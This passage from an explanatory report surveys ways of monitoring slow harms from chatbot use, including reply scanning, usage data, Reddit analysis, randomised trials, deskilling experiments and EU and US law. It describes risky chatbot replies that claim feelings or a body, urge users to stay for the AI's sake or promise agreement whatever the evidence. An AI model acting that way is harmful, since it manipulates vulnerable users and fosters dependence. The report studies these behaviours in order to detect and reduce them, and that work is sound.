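| Usage statistics | Longer sessions, late-night use, more frequent returns | What the person has stopped doing elsewhere |
| Incident reports | Serious events that someone recognised and reported | Slow harms with no single event |
| Social media posts | New complaints, sometimes within days | Harms that people don't notice or don't post about |
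| Randomised trials, repeated every year or two | Small average effects, and whether AI caused them | Rare harms, and which individuals suffered them |
| Early-warning battery | Changes in the skill or well-being of the people tested | Harms with no known early sign, and people who refuse the tests |

The most developed scanning method comes from Microsoft. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) defined eight kinds of risky reply. In these, the AI might claim to be conscious or to have emotions or a body, ask the user to stay for the AI's sake, present itself as better than human company, or promise to agree whatever the evidence. A simple statistical model screens every reply, and a language model then checks those the first model selects. On replies that a person had also labelled, averaged over the eight kinds, 86% of the flags were correct and the system found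 76% of the risky behaviour.

A flag means only that the AI behaved in a way that might contribute to harm. Akpinar and colleagues have not yet tested which patterns of flags predict worse outcomes for users. Their best evidence so far is that the system flagged 14.9% of the AI's replies in conversations from a study of people who reported psychological harm, and 1.5% in a general collection of conversations. That gap is encouraging, but the collections differ in their users and probably in their chatbots, so it doesn't establish that the flagged replies caused the harm.

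The 1.5% may also be wrong. Akpinar and colleagues report that the language model alone flagged only 0.4% of the same replies. The combined system flags a reply only when the language model agrees, so it should flag fewer replies than the language model alone, apart from small random differences. They may have swapped the two figures.

Flags tended to cluster. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. The team sees this as a reason to track flags over time. But the same clustering would appear if some conversations were romantic throughout and others never were, so it doesn't show that the behaviour escalates.

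Role-play also causes problems. In conversations with Replika, a companion app, the language model alone flagged 27% of replies for claiming a body. Most of these contained stage directions, which a user may understand as fiction. And some harms involve no risky replies, as when someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling a relative.

Companies can monitor usage at little cost because they already record when people log in and how long they stay. A sudden change after a product update would be a good reason to investigate. But hours of use are a poor measure of harm to an individual, because a long evening with a chatbot could have replaced either a dinner with friends or an evening of television.

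Incident databases collect events such as deaths, frauds and wrongful arrests. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and they consider these counts severe underestimates. The increase alone can't show whether AI became more dangerous per user, because AI use and press attention also grew over those years. The databases also miss a programmer's gradual loss of the ability to find faults, unless it leads to an accident that someone traces back to that loss.

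Social media can reveal problems faster than a test battery. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It identified 575,000 as describing harm from AI and grouped them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion. These posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. The reaction was visible within days, while monthly tests could have missed the first weeks of it.

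The totals are much rougher than they look. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 of the posts that the language model had accepted, and 15 were not about AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts were wrongly accepted. They also checked 50 rejected posts, found one mistake, and calculated from this that the model catches 97% of relevant posts. But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted, so one mistake in 50 would mean that it missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts and caught nearer 80%. Of the accepted posts, 45% include ordinary frustration with the product, though many of these also describe other harms.

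Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more highly educated than the general population. A more important limitation for slow harms is that people post only about what they have noticed. The method is useful for finding sudden harms and new complaints, but a battery is meant to find changes that the affected person has missed.

Randomised trials are the best way to find small average effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the effect on loneliness in Zhao's experiment, the number of people a trial needs in each group is

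n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

If everyone answers the same questions before the trial, and those answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, about 560 people in each group are enough. Separate results for each of Williams and Scurrell's six life stages would take about 6,800 people in all, which is large for a study but a small share of a popular chatbot's users. Even a trial of that size would provide almost no information about harms as rare as psychosis linked to chatbots. Clinicians' records and reports from families are more useful for those.

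### Objections to testing users

Most harms from AI use have no known early sign that reliably predicts them. Supporters of testing can reply that researchers will only find such signs by testing people repeatedly and seeing who comes to harm. That is a good reason to run a study with volunteers, but not to test the public routinely, because nobody would yet know what the results meant.

The average effects are also small, and loneliness eased when people stopped using AI. Li and colleagues reply that modest effects can matter when they persist or reach many people. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the loneliest 5% of people need help, and AI makes every user 0.1 standard deviations lonelier. If loneliness follows a bell curve, 6.1% of users would then be lonely enough to need help, or 11 million more people among a billion users. But a questionnaire couldn't distinguish them from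 the 50 million who would have needed help anyway, so the remedy would have to be a change to the product or to how people use it.

Testing everyone would also produce many false alarms. Six hearing tests, even with retests, would wrongly flag about 5% of unharmed patients, and the same rate among a billion users would be 50 million people. Scanning replies would also flag many users. If 1.5% of ordinary replies are flagged and the flags are independent, 78% of people who read 100 replies a month will see at least one flagged reply. At 0.4%, 33% will. Clustering lowers these figures, but a single flag is still weak evidence about a user. A developer could avoid most of these false alarms by testing a random sample and acting on group averages, with individual follow-up only for people who already have symptoms.

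Repeated testing also can't show whether AI caused a change unless there is a comparison group. Even results from randomised groups can change on reanalysis. Li and colleagues report that an updated version of Fang's trial found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation, so the apparent advantages of voice over text may have been due to chance.

### Privacy, independence and follow-up

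To find harms that build up slowly over conversations, a developer has to keep and analyse long records of what people confide to a chatbot. Li and colleagues warn that safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and Lange accepts that a duty to know also gives the developer more power over its users. Akpinar and colleagues reduce the problem by scanning only the chatbot's replies, but these often repeat what the user has just said. They also advise against using flags to judge individual users.

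A developer could protect privacy by keeping no records, but that would also be a convenient way to avoid finding out about harm. Lange would allow it if privacy is the real reason, and wants developers to document their reasons so that others can review them. A battery has the advantage that people can see the questions and decide whether to take part. Employees may find it hard to refuse a test from their employer, though, so an outside body could run the tests, give each person their own result and give the employer only the group average. Where patients' safety depends on one person's skill, the employer may need to know more, and should tell employees this before the first test.

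Developers also have a financial interest in finding nothing wrong. Williams and Scurrell add that a company's testers are mostly technically trained adults, who may not anticipate how a child or a confused older person would respond. Much of the research on monitoring comes from the industry, including the work by Akpinar's team, who are at Microsoft, and Rowe's team, who did their study at Google. That doesn't make their results wrong. Outsiders with access to the conversations could repeat Akpinar's method, since it needs only the text of the replies. Lange proposes reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer, access to its monitoring systems and cost estimates, and the authority to publish what they find, though few companies are likely to agree to all of that voluntarily.

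Another objection is that long studies could delay useful products. Li and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the product, so that a tool for a single task needs much less testing than a personal adviser that remembers its users for years. This seems right, though someone would have to decide how much testing general-purpose assistants need, since many people use them as both.

Finally, monitoring may change nothing, as when extra hearing tests for veterans led to almost no changes in treatment. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that audits can become a ritual that produces documents without making anyone safer. To prevent this, they propose measuring coverage, the share of risks at each life stage with a test, a baseline and an alarm threshold. But a company could reach full coverage and ignore every alarm, so a regulator should also ask how many alarms led to product changes and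 how long those changes took.

### Changing the product instead

Replacing the injectable tuberculosis drugs protected patients' hearing without anyone needing to detect the damage first. A safer AI product could likewise protect people without relying on an early sign, including people who would never take a test. Developers would need a trial to show that the new design works, but they wouldn't have to test every user for years afterwards.

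For learners, the obvious change is a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, like the one in Bastani's experiment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer similar learning modes. *Designing Against Deskilling* reviews evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that students can get round the restriction by using an ordinary chatbot.

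The same paper tests a gentler approach with 704 British adults who practised fractions. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. After each problem, some participants received a short description of how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and another group had both the description and the points reduction. Everyone then took a test without AI.

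| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with fewer points for more help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The researchers compared the two groups that had feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback reduced requests for full answers. Test scores were also higher with feedback, at about 66% compared with 60%, but the evidence for this improvement is fairly weak. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, which counts only improvements, but would narrowly have missed significance in the usual two-sided test. Part of the difference also comes from the low score of the group that lost points for asking but got no feedback. The group with feedback alone scored 5 points higher than the group with AI alone, and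 chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

The study also can't show that feedback prevented a loss of skill, because the group with AI alone did not do significantly worse than the group without AI. The assistant's default setting may explain this. Fewer than 40% of people with AI alone ever requested a full answer, whereas most of the AI group in one of Liu's fraction experiments mainly wanted answers. If so, making people ask for the answer may protect their skills about as well as feedback does, and it is simpler. But this comparison between separate experiments is only suggestive, and the test came straight after practice, so it is unknown whether any benefit lasts.

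Using the assistant less did not help by itself. People who lost points for asking used it on about a quarter fewer problems than those with AI alone, yet had the lowest scores in the study. Those low scores may be due to chance, but they don't support a design that only discourages use.

Developers could make similar changes to chatbots that people use for company. Kirk's trial suggests that making a chatbot much less relationship-seeking could reduce attachment across all users. Rowe and colleagues recommend that companies retiring a model give notice, phase it out gradually and let people keep their conversations. Developers could do all this without identifying the most vulnerable users, though some people would lose features they enjoy.

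Safer design helps less when people use the product to get the answer itself. An AI that withheld the location of a polyp until the doctor had looked for it might preserve the doctor's skill, but could also delay the examination or leave the polyp undetected. A battery is therefore most justified for professionals who must sometimes work without AI and whose mistakes harm other people. For most chatbot users, regular randomised trials followed by changes to the product would probably achieve more at lower cost.

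### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still complies with the Act, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*. High-risk uses include grading students and screening job applicants. A general chatbot or companion app doesn't normally count as high-risk just because people use it every day.

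The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and these rules now take effect later than planned. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The August 2026 starting date in Williams and Scurrell is therefore out of date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the postponement formally applies to a different chapter of the Act from the one containing Article 72. But that chapter contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so Article 72 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

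The amendment also weakened the instructions for monitoring. The original text, which DATUREX reproduces, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The European Union's amending law requires only guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027, though providers must still have a plan.

Even when Article 72 takes full effect, it will concern the AI system more than the people who use it. It would require a company that sells AI for colonoscopy to monitor whether the AI still finds polyps, but not to test whether doctors have become worse at finding them without it.

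General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, which the amendment did not postpone. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Commission's AI Office gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, calls for developers to monitor models after release, for instance through user feedback and incident reports, and to report serious harm to people's health, including mental health. It doesn't call for repeated tests of the same users.

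The European Union's amending law also puts the AI Office in charge of most products whose developer made the underlying model. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. That could help with developers grading themselves, but the inspectors can enforce only the duties in the Act.

In the United States, two early state laws cover companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also regularly remind users that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires companies to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, the California law also requires companies to report each year how often they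 referred users to crisis services.

California also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which comes closer to testing users than anything in the European rules. But the law is meant for detecting immediate danger, and it doesn't require a baseline or later tests that would show whether a user is slowly becoming lonelier or more dependent. Neither of these two state laws requires companies to test the same users repeatedly, and neither does Article 72 or the European code, though other states' laws may differ.
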